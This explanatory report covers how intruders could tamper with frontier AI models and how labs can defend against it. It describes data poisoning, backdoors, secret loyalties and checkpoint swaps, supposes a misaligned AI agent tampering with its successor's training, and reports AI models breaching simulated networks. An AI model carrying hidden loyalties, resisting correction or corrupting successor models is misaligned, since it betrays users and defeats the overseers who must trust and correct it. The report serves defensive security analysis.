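# How hackers could tamper with frontier AI models, and how AI labs can defend against it

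## How a frontier AI model is built, and what an intruder could change

Frontier AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are among the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Only a handful of companies, called frontier labs, train them, and a single model may answer questions, write software and draft documents for millions of people. A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Every running copy uses the same weights, so anyone who alters them before release alters the model for all its users.

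Tampering means an unauthorised change to a model or to anything a lab uses to make or run it. It differs from theft, in which an intruder copies a model and leaves the original unchanged. In ordinary software, a reviewer or scanning tool has some chance of finding a malicious edit in the code. But a model learns its behaviour from examples, and Banerjee and Aarne (2026) point out in *AI Integrity* that corrupted examples can change that behaviour without leaving obvious traces in the finished system.

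### From raw data to a model in use

The training pipeline is the data, code, scoring programs and machines that turn raw text into a finished model. Labs organise it in different ways, but the people who maintain a part of the pipeline generally have write access to that part (permission to change its files or systems, not just read them).

A lab first gathers text and code from the public web, buys more from commercial suppliers, and has its existing models write further material, called synthetic data. The total runs to trillions of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Programs called filters then discard what the lab does not want. The engineers who run this stage can change the stored data and the filters. Outsiders can also publish web pages or code repositories that the lab may later collect. Placing material in training data to change the resulting model is called data poisoning.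 Banerjee and Aarne regard poisoning from outside as easy to attempt but hard to target, because the attacker does not know whether the planted text will get past the filters or have the intended effect if it does. An intruder inside the lab could replace a filter with a weaker one, or read its code to learn what it lets through. Poisoned data has no effect until the lab trains a model on it, which may be months later.

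In pre-training, the code feeds this text to the model in batches, compares the model's guess at each next token with the real one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This produces a model with broad knowledge but no settled way of dealing with users. Researchers on the pre-training team can usually change the code and its settings, and administrators can access the machines. An altered line of code starts running once the run loads it, but its effect on the model builds up only as training continues. Checking for tampering is especially hard at this stage. The weights change at every step, so the lab has no fixed reference copy. Banerjee and Aarne add that two runs from the same inputs do not normally produce identical results, so an auditor cannot easily rule out tampering by repeating a run.

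Post-training turns the raw model into an assistant. Staff and contractors write example answers for the model to imitate. In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers and a grader (a program or another model) scores them, so that higher-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The model specification, the developer's written account of how the model should behave, guides both the examples and the graders. An intruder could alter the examples, the graders or the specification, and the change would take effect after the next round of training. Most of the data at this stage is private, so tampering with it usually requires inside access. Banerjee and Aarne think such tampering is more likely to succeed than poisoning web data, because an insider can study the filters and because labs probably vet these smaller datasets less strictly. The second reason is their estimate, not a measured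 result. They also describe how people without inside access could influence a model if the lab trains on user feedback, by coordinating their "thumbs up" ratings to reward answers they want to see more often.

During training, the code saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that point. Staff test several and choose one for release. Someone with write access to the storage could replace the chosen file with a version trained elsewhere, and someone with access to the test records could make a bad checkpoint look acceptable. Neither change requires further training by the lab. Banerjee and Aarne rank cruder edits to the weights as a low priority, since weights set to zero are easy to spot and random noise causes a sudden jump in the error that labs log at each checkpoint. Both of those edits damage the model. A careful substitute that performs normally would be harder to detect,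 and they single out this kind of swap as a concern.

To deploy a model, the lab copies the selected weights onto many servers. Its serving software starts every conversation with a system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. Engineers who run the product can change the prompt and the software without knowing any machine learning. A changed prompt takes effect from the next conversation and lasts until someone restores the old one. An intruder who had already tampered with the weights could also add a phrase to the prompt that triggers hidden behaviour in them.

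### Why protection against theft does not cover tampering

Security specialists divide their work into confidentiality (keeping information secret), integrity (keeping data and systems free of unauthorised change) and availability (keeping systems running). Stealing a model's weights breaches confidentiality, tampering with a model breaches integrity, and a data-centre outage is a failure of availability. Banerjee and Aarne argue that market pressure ensures availability, because outages immediately reduce revenue, and that confidentiality has begun to receive attention. They say integrity has had no comparable framework.

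*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report on confidentiality by the American policy research organisation RAND, covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. RAND described integrity as important but outside the report's scope, and left most data poisoning off its list of attacks because a thief would seldom need it.

The scope matters because a thief and a tamperer need different things. A thief has to read the weights and carry them out. For the largest models the files run to terabytes, and several of RAND's proposed defences exploit that size by keeping the weights in few places, letting staff use them only through software that resists copying, and limiting how fast data can leave the servers. A limit on outgoing data barely hinders a tamperer, whose change may be a few lines of text or code. An attacker who tampers with public training data doesn't need to enter the lab at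 all.

Defences against tampering therefore have to establish whether anything has changed and who approved it. Changes can be detected with a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if anyone edits the file. Approval can be controlled through multi-party authorisation, which requires two or more people to approve a sensitive change. Some measures, such as strict control of logins, help against both theft and tampering. Theft can also make tampering easier, because an intruder who has copied the weights can train an altered version at leisure, although they still need write access to replace the original.

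### Sabotage, subversion and capture

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse (less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run), from subversion, which makes it serve the attacker. Sabotage tends to show up in ordinary performance tests. They thought it was unlikely given how capable AI was at the time, but expected states to become more interested in it as AI becomes central to weapons. The mildest subversion on their list is a steady political slant, which evaluators can detect by asking enough political questions, though behaviour the model conceals is harder to find.

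A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. For example, a coding model might write sound software for most customers but introduce subtle security flaws when the surrounding files indicate a US government project.

A secret loyalty is a model's concealed, deliberately installed disposition to advance one actor's interests. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives the hypothetical example of a model that is helpful on nearly every subject but nudges users towards Pyongyang's view when they ask about sanctions or the Korean peninsula. Concealment is essential to the definition. Kwon and colleagues (2026) observe in *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* that customers, journalists and governments can object to a loyalty that a lab writes openly into its model specification. They also distinguish secret loyalties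 from misalignment that emerges by accident in training. A secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, which gives investigators a place to start.

The line between a backdoor and a secret loyalty is not sharp. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained small models from the Qwen family to favour one politician under narrow conditions. They define a secret loyalty as a measurable rise in the probability of outputs favouring an actor when a private condition holds, which comes close to a backdoor with a beneficiary. Banerjee and Aarne reserve their most serious category for models that scheme on someone's behalf across many situations with no trigger. Kwon and colleagues, as summarised in Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, cover both cases by placing loyalties on two scales: how wide a range of circumstances activates the loyalty,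 and how freely the model chooses how to act on it. A loyalty's position on those scales affects detection, because standard methods for finding backdoors look for the shortcut that a fixed trigger creates inside the model, and a secret loyalty may have no fixed trigger, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*.

Capture means that one person or group covertly determines what a widely used model does. Suppose that several ministries draft their briefings with the same model, and an executive at its developer has secretly made the drafts favour a policy he wants. He has captured the model, whether he used a secret loyalty in the weights or a sentence in the system prompt. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) points out that an entire AI workforce could derive from a few compromised systems, whereas a person who wants to control a human workforce has to win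 people over.

### Who might tamper with a model

RAND sorts attacks by operational capacity (OC), a scale of the people, time, money and prior access behind a single operation. It pairs the OC levels with five security levels (SL1 to SL5), each meant to stop attackers at the OC level with the same number. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints the OC definitions. The figures below are rough upper limits.

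| Level | Means available for one operation | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000, no prior access | Hobbyists |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, $10,000, own attack tools, no prior access | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million, no prior access; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Criminal syndicates, well-resourced terrorist groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
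| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, $10 million, state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many foreign intelligence agencies and leading state-sponsored groups |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion, infrastructure built over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Insiders are at the same level as criminal syndicates because robust defence against either takes a similar investment, though the measures differ. The scale fits theft better than tampering, because the budget column is a poor guide to how easily an attacker could tamper with a model. A single employee who can already edit post-training data may be able to do in an afternoon what would take a well-funded outside team months.

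Banerjee and Aarne judge that states are the most likely to tamper with AI models, because they have a strategic reason, ample resources and a history of comparable operations. A state might want a rival to have flawed software throughout its economy, slanted intelligence assessments, or military drones that ignore targets carrying a certain marking. Past operations include Stuxnet, which struck Iran's nuclear programme, and Triton, malware aimed at industrial safety controls. Neither involved an AI model, so the judgement is a forecast based on means and motive. Fear of exposure and retaliation deters states to some extent. Banerjee and Aarne's real example of AI tampering comes from a lone researcher, "Pliny the Liberator", whose text in public code repositories ended up in the training data of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 2025.

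Banerjee and Aarne leave criminals off their list of main threats because criminals want money, and ransomware, data theft or selling stolen weights would earn them more for less technical effort. They do consider one profitable scheme, in which an attacker biases a model that investment firms rely on and trades ahead of its advice. But the attacker could not predict how closely the firms would follow the model, and would risk attracting regulators' attention. The argument about motive seems sound, but it does not show that criminals lack the ability, and RAND's OC3 category includes some very capable ones. Banerjee and Aarne rate an attempt by terrorist groups as moderately likely, but expect crude poisoning of public data, with a lower chance of success.

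An employee might tamper with a model out of ideology, over a grievance, or because a foreign intelligence service has recruited them. Recruiting an employee may be a state's easiest way in. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that insiders need less skill than outsiders because they start with access. Some employees also do serious damage by accident. Banerjee and Aarne rate deliberate tampering by insiders as moderately likely, with the threat of prosecution as the main deterrent.

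Executives are insiders who can often override security controls, explain odd requests as business needs and influence the reviews that ought to catch them. They might want political influence, commercial advantage or, at the extreme, power over a government. Forethought considers the leaders of AI projects the greatest risk for secret loyalties, ahead of foreign adversaries, while Banerjee and Aarne put states first. They differ largely because they consider different periods. Forethought is concerned with a time when AI surpasses human experts and has replaced much of a lab's staff, so a chief executive could order a secretly loyal successor model without any other human knowing. While the work still needs human engineers, some of them may refuse or report it. A change made by a chief executive counts as unauthorised, and therefore as tampering, only if somebody else has the power to withhold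 authorisation.

The last possible attacker is an AI agent whose goals differ from what its developer intended. It might tamper with its successor's training so that the successor shares its goals. Banerjee and Aarne judged that the models of early 2026 probably couldn't do this, but expected that to change soon. Labs already use models to write code and aim to automate more of their research, so such an agent would have many opportunities to tamper.

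### How long a change lasts

What these attackers can achieve depends partly on when they get in. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* uses the example of a one-year training run. If an attacker installs a secret loyalty in month nine, the remaining three months of legitimate training may erase it, unless the attacker has also trained the model to resist correction. A change at the very end of the run avoids this problem, but labs keep updating models after release, so even a late change may be followed by more training. An attacker can get around this if the altered model helps build the next one, for instance by writing synthetic data that passes on the behaviour.

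| Stage | What can be changed | Access needed | When it acts and how long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Documents, synthetic data, filters | None for public web data; otherwise write access to storage or filter code | After the next training run on that data; later training may weaken it, but the data can affect further models until someone removes it |
| Pre-training | Training code, settings, weights in progress | Write access to the code or the training machines | Builds up during the run; has to survive post-training |
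| Post-training | Example answers, ratings, graders, model specification | Usually staff, contractor or supplier access; users can influence feedback data | After the next round of training; lasts until later training overrides it |
| Checkpoint selection | Saved weights, test results, release records | Write access to checkpoint storage or test records | As soon as the lab deploys the checkpoint; lasts until the lab replaces or retrains it |
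| Deployment | System prompt, serving software, weights on the servers | Write access to the live service | At once for a changed prompt, or when the servers load the altered file; lasts until someone restores the original |

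## Whether AI gives attackers or defenders the advantage at AI labs

An intruder can use AI to find a way into a lab, and the lab can use AI to find the same opening first and close it. Researchers compare these effects using the offence-defence balance, which is the cost of achieving a given result relative to the cost of preventing it. If an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome defences that cost $1 million, the balance favours the defender.

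The balance between attackers and defenders differs from one conflict to another. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, define it relative to a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Someone who wants to take a lab's website offline for an afternoon has an easier task than someone who wants to alter a model's training data and stay unnoticed until release. In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer security and nine that defenders do. He concluded that the field is too varied for a single answer on whether AI favors attackers or defenders, so a general forecast may not hold for a frontier lab.

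### What happens when both sides spend more

Better AI tools act like a bigger budget for attackers and defenders alike, and one might expect the two to cancel out. Garfinkel and Dafoe show why they may not. They consider zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the software's makers and users do not. Suppose a system contains N flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, the defender finds D, and each side's finds are a random sample. A flaw helps the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is

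A × (N − D) / N

as long as neither A nor D exceeds N.

As an attacker and a defender both find more of a system's flaws, the attacker benefits at first and the defender later, a pattern that Garfinkel and Dafoe call offensive-then-defensive scaling. In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides have probably found different ones. That number rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 1.6 at eight each and to zero when both find all ten. The pattern also appears in the effort an attacker needs. To expect one usable flaw, the attacker must find two of the ten if the defender has found five, but all ten if the defender has found nine.

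The model rests on assumptions that may fail at a lab. It assumes that attackers and defenders find flaws independently, but if they use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same ones. Garfinkel and Dafoe calculate that this overlap would favour the defender. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the contest. They think automated bug-finding would decisively favour defence only if defenders found a large majority of the flaws in their systems, and found them faster than new ones arrived. The model also treats a flaw as useless to the attacker as soon as the defender finds it, although in practice someone still has to repair it.

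A defender also has to invest to reach the favourable part of the curve. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), which covers "trailing-edge" organisations that lag behind in security, treats it as trivial that an attacker who invests gains the advantage over a defender who does not.

### Many routes and several barriers

Attackers need to succeed only once, so defenders have to protect every route into a lab's network. If there are n independent routes and an attack on each succeeds with probability p, all the attacks fail with probability (1−p)^n, so the attacker's chance of getting in is 1−(1−p)^n. With 38 routes and a 2% chance on each, that is about 54%. Cutting the chance on each route to 0.5% lowers the total to about 17%, while closing half the routes and leaving the rest at 2% lowers it only to about 32%.

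These inputs are invented, and real routes are not independent. A stolen login may open a dozen routes if the company uses single sign-on (one login system for many internal services), and the security team may close several routes at once after a single alert. The formula also leaves out what an attacker learns from failed attempts.

Lohn's list also includes a reply to the "only once" argument, which is that a single route usually contains several barriers and the attacker has to get through all of them. Suppose the 2% figure comes from two barriers, each of which an attacker passes about 14% of the time. A third barrier of the same quality would reduce the chance of getting through that route to about 0.3%, and the chance of getting through at least one of the 38 routes to about 10%. These figures again assume independence, but an intruder who obtains an administrator's account may pass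 several barriers at once.

Speed also matters, because defenders can catch an intruder partway through an attack. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models large numbers of attacks on layered defences, and compares how fast defenders detect intruders with how fast intruders overcome each layer. In the model, a small change in the ratio of these speeds has the same effect as an exponential change in the number of attacks. AI makes it easier to launch more attacks, but detecting intruders modestly faster could offset a very large increase in attacks.

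According to the paper, it is hard to say which side AI will speed up more, since many tactics on both sides are already fast. Attackers also often choose to work slowly to avoid setting off alerts. Defenders can deliberately slow some things down, for example by requiring human approval for risky actions, limiting transfers or locking accounts after failed logins. A rule that a second person must approve every change to training code could hold up an AI agent for hours, however fast it writes the change.

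### What recent reviews expect

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued in *Tipping the Scales* (2025) that AI had until then helped defenders on balance, because it let them cover more systems and respond in real time. It gave several reasons why this might change. The most capable models need a lot of computing power every time they run, so a defender may be unable to afford them across all its systems, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Sophisticated attacks have also required months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, and a model that could carry out a whole attack would remove that limit. CNAS added that attackers can better tolerate unreliable AI. If a defender's model wrongly shuts down a server, it disrupts the defender's own operations, whereas an attacker whose model makes a mistake can often try again.

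The US National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) reached a firmer conclusion about the near term, which it expects to favour attackers because AI can shorten more of their work than of defenders' work. AI can help attackers find flaws, write code to exploit them and deceive staff in fewer steps and less time. Defenders have to monitor systems, check whether alerts are real, coordinate teams and install updates without breaking anything, and much of that work depends on other people and on systems that have to keep running. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is highly likely to increase the speed, scale and efficiency of hostile actors, but unlikely to change their goals.

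The arguments that AI favours defenders mostly concern their control over their own systems. Lohn notes that defenders design the network, can observe what happens inside it, can add computers and tools where needed, and can prepare to recover from an attack. The National Academies think AI could, in the longer term, turn these advantages into continuous defence. Models would search for flaws, help repair them, watch for intruders and mathematically verify important code, all using one up-to-date picture of the network that an outsider would find hard to obtain.

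However, research intended for defence can also help attackers. For example, an attacker who has a company's code can search it for flaws with the same tool the company uses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that work on defensive AI may speed up offensive capabilities and shift the balance between attackers and defenders in unpredictable ways.

The National Academies' near-term argument seems the strongest of these, because a model that finds flaws faster does not by itself help a large company install fixes faster. But the argument is still expert judgement, and the same review says that there is no widely accepted framework for measuring how well AI systems attack or defend.

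### What models can do in an attack

Some of the most detailed public measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One of its methods uses short, self-contained problems, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a single program. AISI estimates how long each problem would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

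In November 2025 AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months, as it reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* The horizon would grow a little under threefold in a year at the first rate and nearly sixfold at the second. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

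These estimates have wide margins of error. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, few human experts have attempted those six under timed conditions, and the newest models solve almost all of them. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare models over time, so the estimates understate what the models can do with more tokens.

A cyber range, a simulated network in which the model must carry out an attack from start to finish, tests more of what a real intruder has to do. AISI built one called "The Last Ones", a corporate network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path that it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the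 next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which was not a new model release, completed the attack in six of ten attempts.

That network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI therefore said it could not tell whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack a well-defended system.

It has since tested models on a harder range, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 1 December 2026). Unlike the earlier range, Zero Energy has no planted route in. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details, and had to gain administrative control of the part used for research. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every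 time.

| Range | Network | Defences during the test | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small corporate network; 32-step path; model starts with initial access | No active defenders or defensive tools | Claude Mythos Preview 3 of 10, later checkpoint 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Network that includes industrial control systems; model starts with initial access | No active defenders or defensive tools | Later Mythos Preview checkpoint 3 of 10 |
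| Zero Energy | Hardened company network; no planted path; model starts without login details | Automated protection on the machines, but no people or AI responding | GPT-6.2 Astra 12 of 12; GPT-6 Astra every completed run; GPT-5.6 Sol none |

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Both models designed experiments to test their ideas about the network and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

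Several features made the test easier than a real attack. The models ran without the safeguards in their public versions. A router misconfiguration let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines. AISI had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked recent updates. The network was small and entirely on the company's premises, whereas most organisations rely on outside cloud services to manage logins. Most importantly, nobody was watching the alerts. The test therefore leaves out how quickly defenders notice an intruder, which strongly affects the results of the model of layered defences.

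AISI nevertheless called its results "a floor, not a ceiling" for the models' abilities, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could improve those abilities. But Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also noted that the simulated network might be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

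OpenAI had already classified the older of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, as its first at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which is above High in the company's risk framework (*Path to Astra*, September 2026). OpenAI was assessing its own product, so AISI's independent tests are stronger evidence.

On RAND's scale of attackers, an OC2 attacker is a lone professional with a budget of $10,000, which would pay for about 59 median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra. One person with an unrestricted copy of the model might be able to attempt what once required a team, although the scale also counts expertise, time and infrastructure, which tokens don't fully replace.

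Few people outside OpenAI can get such a copy, so attackers who want a model without safeguards may have to use one whose weights anyone can download and modify. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI tested two open-weight models from Chinese developers, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and put them four to seven months behind the best closed models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 matched four-month-old models on short tasks, but on the cyber range The Last Ones it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on that range than a seven-month-old model that was never at the frontier.

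Price may matter to attackers as much as how far open-weight models lag. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt at a range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It also warned that the measured lag can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the large improvements that began with Mythos Preview.

### Finding and repairing flaws with AI

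A model that can break into a network can also show the network's owner where it is weak. AISI built Zero Energy with the American security company SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped review its security architecture, but the misconfigured router still gave the models a better starting position than the designers had intended. On a real network, the owner could have corrected the fault before an intruder found it.

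AISI has tried this on a staging version of its research platform, a copy used to test changes before they go live. Over two weeks, its engineering, security and cyber teams used several frontier models to look for configuration mistakes, and they found and fixed several real issues. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single organisation where people worked alongside the models and had unusual expertise in them. It also does not establish how many mistakes remained, or whether the same teams would have found as many without AI.

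British government cyber specialists have run a similar trial. In their account of it, *When AI leaves the lab*, they warn that a model with a high benchmark score will not necessarily do as well on real systems. This applies to defence as much as attack. A benchmark usually has a known flaw and a clear test of success, while a company's engineers may have to decide whether odd behaviour is a fault, who owns the affected system and what else a repair might break.

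Defenders risk falling behind after a flaw is discovered. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real, judge its importance, write a repair, test it and install it everywhere. Suppose a model reports 50 genuine flaws on Monday and the engineers can safely repair ten a week. On Friday, an attacker could still use 40 of them. Faster discovery therefore does not reduce the danger by the same amount. The NCSC now advises organisations to identify and address vulnerabilities within hours rather than days, which many would struggle to do.

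Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a claim by the security researcher Eric Rescorla that attackers are unlikely to have found the same flaws that defenders find, so repairing those flaws does little to stop attacks. The best study available when they wrote supported him, though not conclusively. AI might weaken the claim by leading both sides to the same flaws. It might also let defenders search so thoroughly that it no longer matters whether attackers are finding the same flaws. There are no good public measurements of either effect yet.

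AI could also write and install the repairs, which would shorten the backlog. But faulty repairs would create new flaws, and the National Academies warn that attackers may be able to manipulate automated security decisions. At a lab, an agent that repairs the training pipeline needs write access to it, so an intruder who misleads the agent may be able to change a model without logging in as an employee. The lab can have a person approve each repair, but it would lose some of the speed it gained from automation.

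### How a lab differs from an ordinary firm

According to ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*, an NCSC review of the year to August 2026 found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways: attackers exploited internet-facing software, sent deceptive messages, misused valid accounts or exploited remote-access services. AI lets attackers look for these familiar openings faster and more cheaply. Smaller organisations are the most exposed because, as Lohn notes, they cannot afford large security teams or the most talented staff. A frontier lab can pay for both, and for staff to monitor its systems around the clock.

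A lab can also use its new models before anyone else, directing them at its own code and networks and repairing what they find while outsiders are still using older ones. If open-weight models continue to lag by four to seven months, the lab keeps this head start after release against attackers who depend on them. Because discoveries overlap, a lab's newer model will probably find much of what an older one could. CNAS's point about computing costs applies less to a company that already operates huge numbers of AI chips. A thousand runs at the median price on Zero Energy would cost $168,000, which is a large sum for a hospital but not for a frontier lab.

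A better model does not guarantee protection, however. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that some uses of AI may favour offence so strongly that defenders cannot rely on having the stronger system. In its example, even a very capable model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped to design. In computer security, a weaker model is enough for an attacker if it finds one flaw that the lab has not fixed. The lab's head start also shrinks if an attacker gets past the safeguards on a released model, steals an unreleased one or works for a state with strong models of its own.

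A lab's code changes quickly because researchers constantly test new ideas and the software for training and serving models has to keep up. Garfinkel and Dafoe's favourable long-run case requires defenders to find flaws faster than new ones arrive. Suppose AI review catches 95% of new flaws before the code goes live. A firm that introduces 20 flaws a year is left with one, while a lab that introduces 1,000 is left with 50. These figures are invented too, but rapid development could offset the benefit of better tools in this way. Stricter review would help but would also slow research.

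Labs also depend on many other companies, including cloud providers, data suppliers, contractors and the maintainers of free software. Some of these are themselves trailing-edge organisations. A small firm that prepares training examples may have no security team, yet its files can help train a model that millions of people use. A lab's early access to a new model protects such a supplier only if the lab shares that access or uses the model to check the supplier's work.

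The greatest difference between AI labs and ordinary firms may be who attacks them. A criminal who wants money can choose among thousands of victims, so an ordinary firm gains a lot by being harder to break into than other firms. A state that wants to influence a particular model has only one lab to target. In the earlier formula, a state with the resources at the top of RAND's scale can raise both the number of routes it tries and its chance of success on each.

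A lab that uses its own models well therefore probably has an advantage over most criminals, and a larger one than an ordinary firm could achieve. The evidence does not support the same confidence about states, which Banerjee and Aarne considered the most likely tamperers. No public test has pitted AI-assisted attackers that skilled against a lab's real defences.

Unlike theft, tampering can sometimes be undone. A thief has succeeded once the files are out, whereas a tamperer's change usually has to stay unnoticed until release and often beyond it. During that time, the lab can detect the change and go back to an earlier checkpoint, but only if the intruder could not also alter the reference copies and approval records. The kind of administrative control that the models gained in Zero Energy might allow an intruder to do that. AISI's range ended once the models had that control, so it did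 not test whether a model could make a lasting change and hide it. AISI has said it is developing ranges with active defences, which would begin to measure how often defenders catch an AI intruder in time.

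## How outsiders have entered AI labs' internal systems

Real intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic give some idea of how well a lab's live defences work. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, lists 38 attack vectors, or ways an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories. The calculation above has the same number of routes.

| Category | What the attacker does |
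|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploits a software flaw, either a zero-day or one the victim has not yet repaired |
| Compromising existing credentials | Steals, guesses or talks someone out of a genuine login |
| Undermining the access control system | Attacks the system that decides who may log in, or the secrets it depends on |
| Bypassing the main security system | Finds a wrong setting, a less protected copy or a weaker way to log in |
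| AI-specific attacks | Exploits machine-learning software, or imitates a model by collecting its answers |
| Non-trivial access to data or networks | Eavesdrops, or reaches computers that have no internet connection |
| Unauthorised physical access | Enters a building, or steals or plants a device |
| Supply-chain attacks | Compromises software, equipment or a supplier that the lab trusts |
| Human intelligence | Bribes, blackmails or recruits an employee, or gets an agent hired |

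RAND wrote the list about theft, but most of it describes ways to gain access, which a tamperer also needs. One exception is training a copy on a model's answers, which leaves the original unchanged. News reports on intrusions are usually much clearer about what the intruder could read than what they could change.

### The 2023 breach of OpenAI's staff forum

In early 2023 an intruder got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest technologies. OpenAI told its staff that April but did not inform outside authorities (Hollingworth, *2023 OpenAI hack revealed*, 2024). It also never announced the breach publicly (GZERO Media, *Oh BTW, OpenAI got hacked and didn’t tell us*). The public learned of it on 4 July 2024 (VCPost, *OpenAI Hack Exposes Employee Forum, Raises Broader Security Concerns*, 2024), when the New York Times published a report based on interviews with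 two anonymous sources.

The intruder read conversations on a discussion forum but reportedly did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. OpenAI has not publicly explained how the intruder got in or how it discovered the breach. One employee warned at the time that a future incident could seriously affect national security. An intruder can't alter a model by reading a forum, but can learn who maintains which system and how colleagues write to each other, which would help in posing as an employee later.

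### Malicious code in software that OpenAI used

Labs build their software partly from free components that outsiders maintain. If an attacker slips malicious code into one of these components, every company that installs the new version runs that code. Two such supply-chain attacks reached OpenAI in the spring of 2026, and the main account of each comes from OpenAI.

The first involved Axios, a free library (unrelated to the news outlet) that programs use to exchange data over the web. In March, attackers published a malicious version of the library, and OpenAI's automated process for signing its Mac apps downloaded and ran it. A developer signs an app with a secret key so that users' computers can check that the app came from that developer and hasn't been altered since. The signing process had access to OpenAI's key. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the key,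 but replaced it anyway. The company reported no evidence that they had reached user data or altered its software.

The second, in May, involved malware known as Mini Shai-Hulud, which steals software developers' login details and uses them to infect more packages automatically. It infected the devices of two OpenAI employees and took a limited amount of login details from internal code repositories that the two employees could access. Those repositories also held signing certificates for OpenAI's apps, so the company had to replace certificates for the second time in about two months. OpenAI again reported no evidence that software had been altered.

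Someone with OpenAI's signing material could have made a fake ChatGPT app that a Mac would accept as genuine. The app could add hidden instructions to every conversation without anyone touching OpenAI's servers or weights, although the attacker would still have to get people to install it. The Axios attack came closer to tampering than the forum breach because the malicious code ran inside a process that prepares software for users. Training pipelines also depend on free software components, and a malicious one could run there with the same permissions as the researchers' own code.

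### Hacktron: from a user forum to OpenAI's code

In July 2026 Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini, researchers at the security start-up Hacktron AI, started from OpenAI's public user forum and reached its private code in less than 72 hours. *Hacking OpenAI* (2026) describes how they did it.

The forum runs on Discourse, discussion software that a separate company makes and hosts. On 23 July the researchers began examining how it handles uploaded images. With help from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, they found a flaw in a free image library that Discourse relied on. The library's developers had fixed the flaw about a year earlier, but the forum was still running a version without the fix. Claude wrote an attack that worked on the researchers' own copy of Discourse but failed on the real forum, which had an extra protection that places data at random locations in memory. Anthropic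 then released Claude Opus 5, which found a way past the protection within hours.

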